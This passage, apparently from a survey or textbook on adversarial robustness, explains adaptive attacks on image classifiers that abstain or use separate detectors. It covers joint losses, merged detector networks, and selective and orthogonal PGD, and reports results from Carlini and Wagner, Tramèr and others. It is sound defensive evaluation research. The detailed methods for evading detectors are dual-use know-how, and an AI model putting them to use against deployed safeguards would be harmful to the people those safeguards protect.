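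Another failure occurred because training sometimes left a thin strip, where a wrong class won, between the region where the network gives the right label and the region where it abstains. PGD with a fixed step size could jump over this strip. Laidlaw and Feizi fixed this by shrinking the steps as the attack went on. During training on CIFAR-10, the first attack step with the abstain loss was 4/255, half the budget, and each later step was 20% shorter, so the tenth and last was about 0.5/255.

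Local maxima are the reason for the interpolated and switched losses. The following invented example has a wrong class on the far side of the abstain region, and the attack moves towards it from left to right:

| | Clean image | Edge of abstain region | Inside abstain region | Far side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True logit | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Reject logit | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong logit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
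| Ordinary margin | −5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Abstain loss | −5 | −2 | −3 | 1 |

An attack that follows the abstain loss stops at the edge of the abstain region, because going further in lowers the loss from −2 to −3. The ordinary margin keeps rising all the way across, but following it alone could just as easily lead the attack to a point where the reject class wins by a large amount. The interpolated loss begins as the ordinary margin, which can carry the attack into the abstain region, and ends as the abstain loss, which then drives it out again. In the example, the interpolated loss increases from the edge to the inside until 80% of the steps have passed. The switched loss changes abruptly from the ordinary margin to the abstain loss halfway through the attack.

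This matches what Laidlaw and Feizi saw during training. Attacks using the abstain and sum losses tended to find errors in the gaps next to the correct region, while attacks using the other two losses tended to find them on the far side of the abstain region. A network trained against only one kind of attack was usually weak against the other, so Laidlaw and Feizi chose randomly between the abstain and interpolated losses for each training attack on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, they also included the sum loss.

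### DeepFool-Abstain

They also adapted DeepFool, an attack without a fixed step size. At each iteration, DeepFool approximates the logits as linear functions of the image and computes the smallest change that would cross the nearest decision boundary. It applies that change, recomputes the approximation and repeats until the label changes.

In the simpler adaptation, the attack aims only at real wrong classes and considers the boundary with whichever of the true class and the reject class is currently ahead. This can go wrong if the step gets past one of them but leaves the image in the other's region. DeepFool-Abstain considers both boundaries together. For each wrong class i, it finds the smallest change d, measured by L∞, for which the linear approximation gives

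z_i − z_y ≥ 0 and z_i − z_a ≥ 0

It then applies the change and projects the result back into the budget. If the approximation is accurate, a single step reaches the wrong class. Laidlaw and Feizi kept both versions of DeepFool out of training to test the networks against unseen attacks.

### What the six attacks found

The table shows adversarial error for five CARL networks trained with ℓ₁. The four PGD attacks had 100 steps each and the two DeepFool attacks had 50. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The last column counts an image if any of the six attacks succeeded on it.

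| Network | Abstain | Sum | Interpolated | Switched | DeepFool | DeepFool-Abstain | Any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, λ = ½ | 53.2% | 40.3% | 53.7% | 53.9% | 54.0% | 52.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 1 | 27.1% | 13.5% | 28.7% | 30.1% | 25.8% | 23.6% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 2 | 15.0% | 10.9% | 16.0% | 15.8% | 13.1% | 12.2% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 4 | 11.3% | 8.0% | 11.0% | 10.7% | 7.2% | 6.8% | 13.9% |
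| MNIST, λ = 4 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.8% |

For the CIFAR-10 network with λ = 1, an evaluator who used only the sum loss would have reported an error of 13.5%, while the six attacks together found 35.8%. The strongest single attack, the switched loss, missed about one in six of the vulnerable images. It was one of the attacks that Laidlaw and Feizi had not used in training.

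The evaluator also could not have known in advance which attack to pick, because a different one worked best on each of the four CIFAR-10 networks. On MNIST, the interpolated and switched losses found no errors, so someone who had chosen the switched loss because it did best on CIFAR-10 with λ = 1 would have declared the MNIST network perfectly robust. More careful design did not guarantee a stronger attack either, since DeepFool-Abstain found fewer errors than the simpler DeepFool attack on every CIFAR-10 network.

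A single attack came closest to the combined result on the network that abstained least. That network, with λ = ½, rejected only 3.7% of clean images, and the best attack missed about 2% of the vulnerable ones. The other three CIFAR-10 networks rejected between 30% and 45% of clean images, and the best attack on each missed between 16% and 20% of the vulnerable ones. The 84 runs that Stutz and colleagues combined on SVHN fit the same pattern. A reject option seems to make a classifier harder to attack in a way that can be mistaken for robustness. An evaluator who relies on one attack is therefore likely to overestimate robustness more for a classifier that abstains often than for one that rarely does, and a comparison between the two will favour the wrong one if their true errors are close.

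The combined figures are lower bounds, and they come from attacks that CARL's designers built. Chen and colleagues did not test CARL in their 2023 attacks, so their results do not show whether a multi-target search would raise CARL's error as much as it did for confidence-calibrated training.

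## Attacking a separately trained rejector

If a classifier abstains only when its confidence is below a threshold, an attacker can get a wrong label accepted by pushing that label's probability high enough. A detector with its own parameters can still reject an image that the classifier confidently mislabels, and an image that passes the detector may still be classified correctly. The attacker therefore needs a loss that covers both models.

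### The joint loss

The simplest such loss is a sum:

L(x̃) = L_label(x̃, y) + λ · L_accept(x̃)

PGD then maximises L within the perturbation budget. The label term can be the cross-entropy, the logit margin, or log p_t for a wrong class t the attacker chooses. The acceptance term depends on what the detector computes. If the detector is a network with a single logit D(x) that is positive for inputs it rejects, the term can be −D(x̃). If the detector estimates the density of normal images, the term can be the logarithm of the estimated density at x̃. If it measures the distance to training images, the term can be the negative of that distance.

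The weight λ sets the tradeoff between the attacker's two goals. If λ is too small, the attack tends to end at a confidently misclassified input that the detector rejects. If it is too large, the attack barely changes the clean image, which the detector already accepts. The right value also depends on the scale of each term. If the margin changes by about 10 during an attack and the log-density by about 1,000, then with λ = 1 the density determines nearly every step.

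### Ten detectors from 2016 and 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten defences from seven papers. Three use a second neural network, or an extra class, to recognise adversarial images. Three use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites data as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much their weights vary across the training set. Two use statistical tests, one randomises the network, and one blurs the image.

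They considered three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker runs an oblivious attack. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the parameters of both models. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defence and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. This attacker trains a substitute on other data, attacks it, and relies on the resulting images also fooling the original.

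Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that gives the image a chosen wrong label t, by minimising

‖x̃ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x̃)

ℓ(x̃) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − z_t, −κ )

Here lower values of ℓ are better for the attacker, and a binary search finds the constant c. The attack nearly always succeeds eventually, so the main result is the average L2 distance it needed. On an undefended MNIST network, that distance was 2.05.

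| Defence | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST: 98.5% detected | 100% success, distance 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST: 98% detected | 100% success, distance 2.31 |
| Detector network on inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% detected, with 28% of clean images refused | Distance 0.227, up from 0.169 |
| PCA of the image | Detected on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded by changing only the leading components |
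| Classifier that sees only the leading components | Not reported | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of hidden layers | MNIST: 62% detected, with 37% of clean images refused | Not reported |
| Test comparing two sets of images | Not detected, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not reported |
| Kernel density of the last hidden layer | Detected on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: distance 3.81 |
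| Variation under random dropout | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, MNIST distance 3.68 |
| Blurring the image | MNIST: stops 80% of low-confidence attacks | No increase in distance |

Several of these defences had done much better against weaker attacks. The detector on inner layers caught 99% of images from two simple attacks, but it was already nearly useless against Carlini and Wagner's oblivious attack because it refused 28% of clean images. They found this detector hard to train, so a better-tuned version might have done somewhat better. They had to rebuild seven of the ten defences because the code was not available.

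Hendrycks and Gimpel's PCA detector worked on MNIST because the border pixels of the digit images are almost always exactly zero. The last principal components consist mostly of those pixels, and ordinary attacks change the pixels slightly, which makes the adversarial images detectable. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the researchers found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images on that dataset.

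Attackers without the parameters still succeeded, but they usually had to change the image much more. Against an undefended MNIST network, images made on a substitute succeeded 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for an attacker who had the parameters. Against the network with an extra class, the success rate was the same and the distances were 5.3 and 2.26, so the extra class added little protection against either attacker. For the density detector, however, an attacker who built a substitute from 5% of the training data needed no larger change than one who had the parameters.

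The average distance doesn't give the robust error with rejection at any one budget. An attacker limited to an L2 distance of 3 might fail on many digits protected by the density detector, even though the unlimited attack gets past it. But on CIFAR-10 the altered images looked the same as the originals for every defence, even dropout, which made the necessary distance about five times larger.

Carlini and Wagner found that detector networks were the least effective of the designs they tested. Training the detector on adaptive attacks can help. It improved Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, but the verifier still accepted more than half of the adversarial examples.

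### Merging the classifier and the detector

To attack the separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single network G. Suppose the classifier has N classes with logits z₁, …, z_N. The merged network has N + 1 outputs:

Gᵢ(x) = zᵢ for i = 1, …, N

G_{N+1}(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max over j of zⱼ

The last output stands for "detected". When D(x) is positive, the factor D(x) + 1 is above 1, so the last output is larger than every class's logit. When D(x) is negative, the last output is smaller than the largest logit, and G predicts whatever the classifier predicts. G therefore predicts class t exactly when the classifier predicts t and the detector accepts the image. This requires the largest logit to be positive. The attacker can ensure that by adding the same constant to all N logits, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

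The attacker can now run the ordinary attack on G, using G's outputs in place of the logits. Suppose the logits are (2, 8, 1), the second class is the target, and D = 0.5. The "detected" output is 1.5 × 8 = 12, so the loss is 12 − 8 = 4 and the attack continues. If later steps lower D to −0.25 and leave the logits unchanged, the "detected" output falls to 6 and the loss to −2, so the attack has succeeded.

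The merged network in effect turns the separate detector into an extra reject class, and it removes the need to choose λ by hand. Once the target class's logit exceeds those of the other classes, the loss simplifies to D(x̃) · z_t, so the target's logit sets the weight on the detector. Laidlaw and Feizi's abstain loss similarly compares the wrong class with its highest-scoring alternative.

Multiplying by the largest logit also keeps the "detected" output on roughly the same scale as the others. This matters because the attack uses a single constant c to balance the loss against the distance. If the loss varied by several orders of magnitude during the search, no value of c would work throughout.

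The dropout detector runs the image through the network many times, with a random set of units switched off each time, and rejects the image if the predicted probabilities vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by building a merged network with this variation in place of D, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They attributed this to the scale of the loss, because the variation is computed from probabilities rather than logits. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a fairly good defence.

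For their second attempt, they dropped the acceptance term altogether. They fixed several random versions of the network and added up the ordinary attack loss over all of them:

ℓ′(x̃) = Σₖ ℓₖ(x̃)

If every version predicts class t, further random versions probably will too, so the predictions vary little and the detector accepts the input. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

### A loss for the density detector

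The kernel density detector compares an image with training images of the class that the classifier predicts for it. Let h(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer, X_t the training images of the predicted class t, and σ a width that the defender chooses. The acceptance score is

KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ over s in X_t of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

An image close to many training images in this hidden space gets a high score. Here Carlini and Wagner used a joint loss with an explicit acceptance term, minimising

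‖x̃ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x̃) + ℓ₂(x̃) )

ℓ₂(x̃) = max( −log KDE(x̃) − m, 0 )

The logarithm is necessary because the density can be extremely small. If the squared distance to every training image is 50σ², the density and the scale of its gradient are both about 2 × 10⁻²², while the negative logarithm of the density is 50.

The constant m is the median of −log KDE over the training set, so the acceptance term falls to zero once the image has a higher density than half the training images. After that, only the label and the distance matter. This target is strict, because a detector that rejected half of all normal images would be useless. A deployed detector would use a lower density threshold, and an attacker aiming just above it could probably succeed at a distance below the reported 3.81.

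The attack has two phases, which lets the attacker use a different c in each. The first phase ignores the detector and finds an image that the classifier mislabels. The second starts from that image and minimises the joint loss. To save computation, Carlini and Wagner calculated the density from a random sample of 100 training images.

On CIFAR-10 they didn't need any of this, because in 80% of cases the oblivious attack's image already had a higher density than the clean image it came from. Adversarial training doesn't seem to make the method work either. When Pang and colleagues later tried it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under an oblivious PGD attack, the area under the ROC curve for separating right from wrong predictions was 0.588, against 0.768 for plain confidence.

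### Rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues designed a rejector that corrects the classifier's confidence instead of replacing it. They start from the true confidence, p_y(x), which is the probability the classifier gives to the true label. When the classifier labels an input correctly with confidence above one half, the true confidence equals the confidence, so it is also above one half. When the classifier mislabels an input with confidence above one half, the wrong class has more than half of the probability, so the true confidence is below one half. Accepting only inputs for which both quantities exceed one half would therefore leave only correct predictions.

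The true label is unknown when the classifier is in use, so the method learns an estimate. A small additional network reads the classifier's last hidden layer and outputs a number A(x) between 0 and 1. The acceptance score, called rectified confidence, is

R(x) = A(x) · max over i of pᵢ(x)

The ideal value of A is p_y(x) divided by the confidence, which makes R equal to the true confidence. This ideal value is 1 for a correct prediction and lower for a wrong one. Pang and colleagues train the additional network and the classifier together on adversarial examples, using a loss that pulls R towards the true confidence.

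Their main theorem allows for errors in A. It assumes that A(x) is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, where 0 ≤ ξ < 1. Any input that meets this condition and has confidence above 1/(2 − ξ) then has R above one half if it is correctly labelled and below one half if it is mislabelled. The theorem also covers a version of the condition that bounds the ratio between A(x) and its ideal value.

To prove this, let q be the confidence, where q · (1 − ξ/2) is above one half by assumption. If the prediction is correct, A is at least 1 − ξ/2, so R is at least q · (1 − ξ/2). If it is wrong, R is at most p_y + q · ξ/2. Since p_y is at most 1 − q, R is then at most 1 − q · (1 − ξ/2), which is below one half. With ξ = 0.2, for example, A may be off by 0.1 and the confidence must exceed about 0.56.

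The weak point is that the condition on A has to hold at the perturbed image, which the attacker chooses. If a perturbation makes A badly wrong, the theorem no longer applies to that image, and the defender can't tell because calculating the error requires the true label. Pang and colleagues argue that an accurate A is easier to learn than a robust classifier. Based on a comparison with a 20-class classification problem, they estimate that 70% to 90% of ordinary CIFAR test images could meet the condition with ξ = 0.1. For a guarantee over the whole budget, they suggest the performance of certified defences as a guide. They also acknowledge that only about half of the adversarial images in one of their experiments had the provable separation. Most of their tests refuse inputs on R alone, without using the pair of thresholds.

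### The designers' attacks on rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues tested five joint losses on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with 500 steps and ten restarts each. The label term was either the cross-entropy or the classifier's confidence. The acceptance term was either log R or the loss used to train A, and they tried several weights for each combination. One of the five attacked each wrong class separately. They report that, under all five losses, accepting inputs by rectified confidence gave higher accuracy on the accepted inputs than accepting them by plain confidence.

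Another test used Carlini and Wagner's approach of searching for the smallest successful change, with an added term for the acceptance score. An attack counted as successful if the classifier was wrong and the score was above the training-set median. The table gives the L∞ distances in steps on the 0–255 colour scale. The energy-based rejector treats the classifier's outputs as an unnormalised density.

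| Rejector | CIFAR-10, classifier only | CIFAR-10, classifier and rejector | CIFAR-100, classifier only | CIFAR-100, classifier and rejector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 14.3 | 30.5 | 8.2 | 23.1 |
| Energy-based | 14.7 | 37.5 | 8.6 | 25.7 |
| Rectified confidence | 15.0 | 38.6 | 8.5 | 28.7 |

On CIFAR-10, fooling both parts of the rectified classifier took more than twice the change needed to fool the classifier alone, and almost five times the usual budget of 8. These distances probably overstate the strength of all three rejectors. As with the density detector, the attack had to beat the median score, a stricter requirement than the thresholds in the paper's other tests, which refuse at most 5% of correctly labelled inputs. The distance is also overestimated if the search gets stuck.

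### Why the logarithm of a product is a joint loss

The multi-target attack on a confidence threshold has a natural counterpart for rectified confidence. For each wrong class j, the attacker searches for the input that maximises

log[ A(x̃) · p_j(x̃) ] = log A(x̃) + log p_j(x̃)

The right-hand side is a joint loss with label term log p_j, acceptance term log A and λ = 1. The terms have equal weight because the defence multiplies p_j by A, so the attacker doesn't need to tune λ. If the threshold θ is above one half, the attacker reaches the goal exactly when the product is at least θ. Neither factor can exceed 1, so a product of at least θ means that p_j is also at least θ, which makes j the predicted label.

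Other ways of combining the two terms can rank candidates wrongly. Suppose θ = 0.55 and the search has found two images:

| | A | p_j | Product | log A + log p_j | A + p_j | 2 log A + log p_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.540 (refused) | −0.62 | 1.50 | −0.72 |
| Second image | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.563 (accepted) | −0.58 | 1.50 | −0.86 |

The equal-weight sum of logarithms correctly ranks the second image higher. Adding the numbers without logarithms produces a tie, and doubling the weight on log A ranks the rejected image higher.

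In 2023, Chen and colleagues retested rectified confidence with an ensemble of attacks adapted to each defence. They compared it with a plain confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network, at the same false-rejection rate. The table shows robust error with rejection.

| Dataset | Budget | Plain confidence | Rectified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
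| SVHN | 8/255 | 53.9% | 55.2% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 89.5% | 88.7% |

The learned score made no clear difference. With 1,000 test images per dataset, gaps of about one percentage point could easily be due to chance. The advantage was already small under the oblivious PGD attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where Pang and colleagues measured 58.2% accuracy among accepted inputs with rectified confidence and 57.3% with plain confidence.

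### Rejectors that read hidden layers

The density detector uses one hidden layer, but other rejectors combine several. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) describes a common structure for them. At each chosen layer, a layer detector turns the activations into one score per class, which is high if the input looks like a normal member of that class. A combiner merges the layers' scores into a final score s_j for each class j. The system returns the class with the highest final score, unless that score is below a threshold θ, in which case it abstains.

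In deep neural rejection, an earlier defence of this type, the layer detectors and the combiner are support vector machines. Each one compares its input u with stored training examples, and each stored example uᵢ adds a term to the score proportional to exp(−γ‖u − uᵢ‖²), where γ is a constant. These terms shrink as the input moves away from all the stored examples, so unfamiliar inputs score below the threshold. On CIFAR-10, deep neural rejection needed 25,555 stored examples. FADER replaces the support vector machines with small networks that learn a limited number of reference points, reducing the total to 900.

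These systems look harder to attack than they are. The original classifier's output plays no part in the final decision, so the attacker only has to deal with the scores s_j. Each score is a differentiable function of the hidden activations, and these are differentiable functions of the image. The chain rule therefore gives a gradient through the combiner, the layer detectors and the network's layers all the way back to the pixels. Crecchi and colleagues use it to minimise

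Ω(x̃) = s_y(x̃) − max over j ≠ y of s_j(x̃)

where j runs over the real classes and leaves out the refusal option. The loss needs no separate acceptance term, because a wrong class's score produces both the label and the acceptance if it rises far enough.

But Ω can also fall without that score rising. Suppose θ = 0.67. An image with s_y = −0.4 and a best wrong score of 0.5 has Ω = −0.9, and the system refuses it. Another with s_y = 0 and a best wrong score of 0.8 has Ω = −0.8, and the system accepts the wrong label. The attack selects the first image because its Ω is lower. Maximising each wrong class's score separately would avoid this mistake, as it does for a confidence threshold.

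Crecchi and colleagues found that their attack on deep neural rejection often got stuck inside the refusal region, where the exponential terms are so small that the gradient nearly vanishes. They got around this by computing gradients from a smoother copy of the detector with a smaller γ. At each step, they also tried a range of step sizes, each double the last, and kept the best.

With thresholds that refused 10% of clean images, all the rejectors lost accuracy more slowly under this attack than an undefended network did as the L2 budget grew. FADER did about as well as the larger systems it replaced. Every rejector's accuracy rose at first as the budget increased from zero, which Crecchi and colleagues attribute to slightly altered images landing in the refusal region. Part of the rise comes from the scoring, which penalises refusals only on clean images. But once the budget is above zero,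 increasing it can't weaken the strongest possible attack, because every smaller perturbation is still allowed. Any further rise would mean that the attack was missing accepted misclassifications reachable with a smaller change.

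## Keeping the two goals from working against each other

The weight λ in a joint loss can be hard to set even with only one detector to fool. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) attacked an early version of the Honeypot defence using the cross-entropy plus a weighted acceptance term. He tried values by hand and found λ = 5 too small and λ = 10 too large. With λ = 8, the area under the detector's ROC curve fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The defence's designers had tried the same kind of loss without success, and Carlini could not explain why his attempt worked.

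### Why a fixed weight can fail

Suppose the perturbation budget allows ten units of change, and each unit raises either the label score or the acceptance score by 1. The attack succeeds if the label score rises by at least 6 and the acceptance score by at least 3, so it needs nine of the ten units. The attacker maximises the label score plus λ times the acceptance score.

If λ is below 1, each unit adds more to the joint loss when it goes to the label score, so all ten go there and the detector rejects the image. If λ is above 1, all ten go to the acceptance score and the classifier keeps the right label. At λ = 1, every split gives the same loss. No value of λ therefore gives a split that works a higher loss than every split that fails.

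Real losses are curved, so some range of weights usually works, but it can be as narrow as the one Carlini found. Bryniarski and colleagues call the underlying problem perturbation waste, in which the attack goes well beyond what one goal requires while the other remains unmet. The attacker doesn't know the right range of λ in advance and has to use the same value for the whole search. In the worst case, no single value works from the first step to the last.

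The search can also stall when the two gradients point in opposite directions. If the label gradient is (2, 0) and the acceptance gradient is (−1, 0), a joint loss that weights the acceptance term by λ = 2 has a gradient of zero, so PGD stops there even if it has met neither goal.

The more terms an attack's loss has, the harder it is to balance them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 published defences they re-examined, nearly all of which came with an adaptive attack by their own designers. For one detector, the designers' attack summed four loss terms and put a weight on only one. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the label term would dominate and the other three would hardly affect the result.

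### Searching for the weight, capping and ordering

The attacker can search for λ separately on each image, starting by running the whole attack with a middling value. If the classifier returns a wrong label but the detector refuses the image, the attacker raises λ. If the detector accepts the image but the label is still right, the attacker lowers it. Halving the interval ten times takes ten full attacks, and the search is reliable only if a larger λ consistently moves the result towards acceptance. It also can't help in the ten-unit example, where no value of λ works.

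An attack on a detector with several scores needs a weight for each score. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector with two scores, based on inconsistencies between a network's layers. Its adaptive attack puts both scores on a common scale, which fixes their relative weights, and then sweeps a single λ for the detector as a whole. Each score was generally most vulnerable to an attack aimed directly at it, so the relative weights probably matter too.

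A cap removes the reason for the waste. In the ten-unit example, the attacker can maximise

min(label score, 6) + λ · min(acceptance score, 3)

The largest possible value is 6 + 3λ, and only a successful split reaches it, so any positive λ works. Carlini and Wagner's loss for the density detector already had a similar cap on its acceptance term.

Tramèr and colleagues combined a cap with a fixed order, aiming first for a wrong label and then for acceptance. They attacked a defence with an ordinary classifier and one adversarially trained detector per class. The system accepts an image if the detector for the predicted class scores it high enough. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But if the classifier returns "dog" while the "deer" detector has the highest score, that attack raises the deer score,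 which doesn't affect whether the system accepts the image.

The replacement picks a target class t at the start. With D_t as the score of that class's detector, the attacker maximises

L(x̃) = z_t − max over i ≠ t of zᵢ, while this margin is below κ

L(x̃) = D_t(x̃), once the margin reaches κ

The small positive constant κ keeps the new label from flipping back after a slight further change. A larger margin would not help, because this defence doesn't use the classifier's confidence. Fixing t also keeps the attack from losing its progress on one wrong class's detector, which would happen if the prediction moved to another wrong class halfway through.

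Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 attack steps for each wrong class on CIFAR-10 and kept the best result. At a budget of 8/255 and a false-rejection rate of 5%, this lowered accuracy to 11%, compared with 30% under the designers' own attack. In another version of the defence, the detector with the highest score also determines the label. The designers' attack on this version maximised the highest wrong-class score, which an attack can do by raising every detector's score equally, without changing the label. The corrected loss lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%. Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so these attacks had probably found most of the adversarial examples available within the budget.

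### Following one gradient at a time

Bryniarski and colleagues drop the weight altogether. Their attacks aim at a target class t that the attacker picks in advance. Let u be the gradient that makes t more likely and v the gradient of the acceptance score. Selective PGD repeats three operations:

1. If the classifier does not yet return t, take a step along u.
2. If it does return t, take a step along v.
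3. Bring the image back within the budget.

This is close to the capped loss above with κ = 0. The attack never takes a step toward a goal it has already met, and it never adds the gradients, so it doesn't matter if one is a thousand times larger than the other. Simple alternation also keeps the gradients separate, but it can waste steps on a goal it has already met. For example, *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes an attack that works on the classifier in odd-numbered steps and on the detector in even-numbered ones, regardless of which goal still needs work.

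Selective PGD can still undo its own progress if the gradients oppose each other, as u = (4, 0) and v = (−1, 1) do. To first order, a small step changes each score by the step size times the dot product of the step direction and that score's gradient. The table leaves out the step size.

| Step | Direction | Change in label score | Change in acceptance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label gradient alone | (4, 0) | +16 | −4 |
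| Acceptance gradient alone | (−1, 1) | −4 | +2 |
| Equal-weight sum | (3, 1) | +12 | −2 |
| Label gradient, acceptance projected out | (2, 2) | +8 | 0 |
| Acceptance gradient, label projected out | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |

The equal-weight step lowers the acceptance score, even though half of the joint loss is meant to raise it. Selective PGD takes the step in the first or second row, depending on the current label, and each step toward one goal undoes some of the progress on the other.

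Orthogonal PGD makes the same choice between goals but uses the last two rows. It removes from the chosen gradient the part that lies along the other one:

- If the classifier does not yet return t: u − (u·v / v·v) · v
- If it does return t: v − (u·v / u·u) · u

In the example, u·v = −4 and v·v = 2, so the label step is (4, 0) + 2 · (−1, 1) = (2, 2). This step leaves the acceptance score unchanged to first order and raises the label score half as much as the full gradient would.

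In this example, the projected step is the same as the joint-loss step with λ = 2, and any λ between 2 and 4 would raise both scores. Orthogonal PGD in effect computes a new λ from the gradients at every step.

However, the more directly the gradients oppose each other, the less of the label gradient the projection keeps. With v = (−1, 0.1), the projected step raises the label score by only about 0.16, 1% of what the full gradient achieves. When the gradients agree, the projection removes the part of the label step that would also raise the acceptance score. With v = (1, 1), the plain label step would raise the acceptance score by 4, while the projected step, (2, −2), leaves it unchanged. The guarantee also holds only for small steps. Taking the sign of each entry, as ordinary L∞ PGD does, or clipping the image back to the budget can mean the step is no longer perpendicular to v.

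Anyone implementing the method should check the formula against a small example like this one, because the formula that Bryniarski and colleagues print, read in standard notation, projects the wrong way round. It would give a label step of (5, 0) here, which lowers the acceptance score by 5. They write that the step should be orthogonal to the other gradient, and the formulas above compute that orthogonal step.

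Carlini had already used a forerunner of both methods on the Honeypot defence. When the classifier was wrong, his attack followed the plain acceptance gradient, and when it was right, the attack followed a label gradient with the acceptance direction removed. The detector's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.46 to 0.02 at the same budget, and it caught no adversarial examples at a 10% false-rejection rate. The attacker didn't need to know the activation pattern that the detector looks for, because he could estimate it by averaging the activations of ordinary adversarial examples. The designers responded by adding more randomness and layers to the defence.

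### Results on four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the Honeypot defence and three others. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise adversarial images from the activations in the classifier's dense layers. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier that sees a wavelet-transformed version of the image. This is based on the theory that adversarial images lie near sharply curved boundaries, where the two classifiers disagree. The steganalysis detector adapts methods for finding messages hidden in pictures to detect disturbed relationships between neighbouring pixels. The experiments used ImageNet for the steganalysis detector and CIFAR-10 for the other three defences.

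The table shows how often the classifier returned the chosen wrong label and the detector accepted the image. The second column gives the success rate from each defence's original evaluation. "FRR" is the false-rejection rate.

| Defence | Original | Attack | ε = 0.01, FRR 5% | ε = 0.01, FRR 50% | ε = 0.031, FRR 5% | ε = 0.031, FRR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | Orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
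| | | Selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | Orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| | | Selective | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | Orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| | | Selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | Orthogonal | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

None of the four detectors offered any real protection at the larger budget (about 8/255) and the usual 5% rate. The targets were random wrong classes, so an attacker who accepted any wrong label would have had an easier task.

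The results at the smaller budget are more mixed. Against Dense Layer Analysis, orthogonal PGD succeeded 37.4% of the time and selective PGD 83%. This may be because the gradients opposed each other so directly that little of them remained after the projection. At the 50% rate, orthogonal PGD did much better than selective PGD on the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, as it had on the Honeypot defence. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and count an image as an error if either succeeds.

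The steganalysis result is the least certain. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector themselves, replaced its original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network, and used the simpler of its two sets of pixel statistics. They ran only orthogonal PGD, because the detector processes only about one image per second. They also found it difficult to make an altered image look more normal than the original. This fits the success rates of 54% and 62% in the 50% columns, since an attack that only preserved each image's original score would succeed about half the time.

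They advise against applying either method blindly to new defences. Other methods can also avoid perturbation waste, and a different detector may need one of them.

### Copying a clean image from another class

Another approach replaces the two goals with a single target. The attacker picks a clean image of the wrong class and alters the original image until the network's internal values for it match those for the chosen image. If the match is close, the classifier returns the wrong class, and a detector that uses those values does not flag the altered image.

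Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that shows why this can be better than a joint loss. It adds random noise to the image and checks how the logits change. For each class i other than the predicted class c, let mᵢ(x) = z_c − zᵢ be the margin by which the prediction leads. With η as the noise, the detector computes

dropᵢ(x) = mᵢ(x) − E[ mᵢ(x + η) ]

and refuses the image if the drop is too large for any class. The assumption is that noise disturbs adversarial images more than clean ones.

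The following invented numbers show what happens to different attacks if the detector refuses drops above 3:

| Image | Margin | Average margin under noise | Drop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 9 | 1 | Right label, accepted |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 | Refused |
| Smallest change that flips the label | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 | Refused |
| Logits copied from a clean image | 10 | 8 | 2 | Wrong label, accepted |

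PGD maximises its loss and ends with a margin far above that of any clean image. An attack that seeks the smallest change ends next to the decision boundary, where noise easily pushes the image back across it. The original evaluation also included a version of PGD averaged over the noise, but its success rate stayed low. Tramèr and colleagues explain that averaging makes the wrong label withstand noise but leaves the margin abnormally large.

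Their own attack picks a clean image x_t from another class and uses PGD to minimise

‖z(x̃) − z(x_t)‖²

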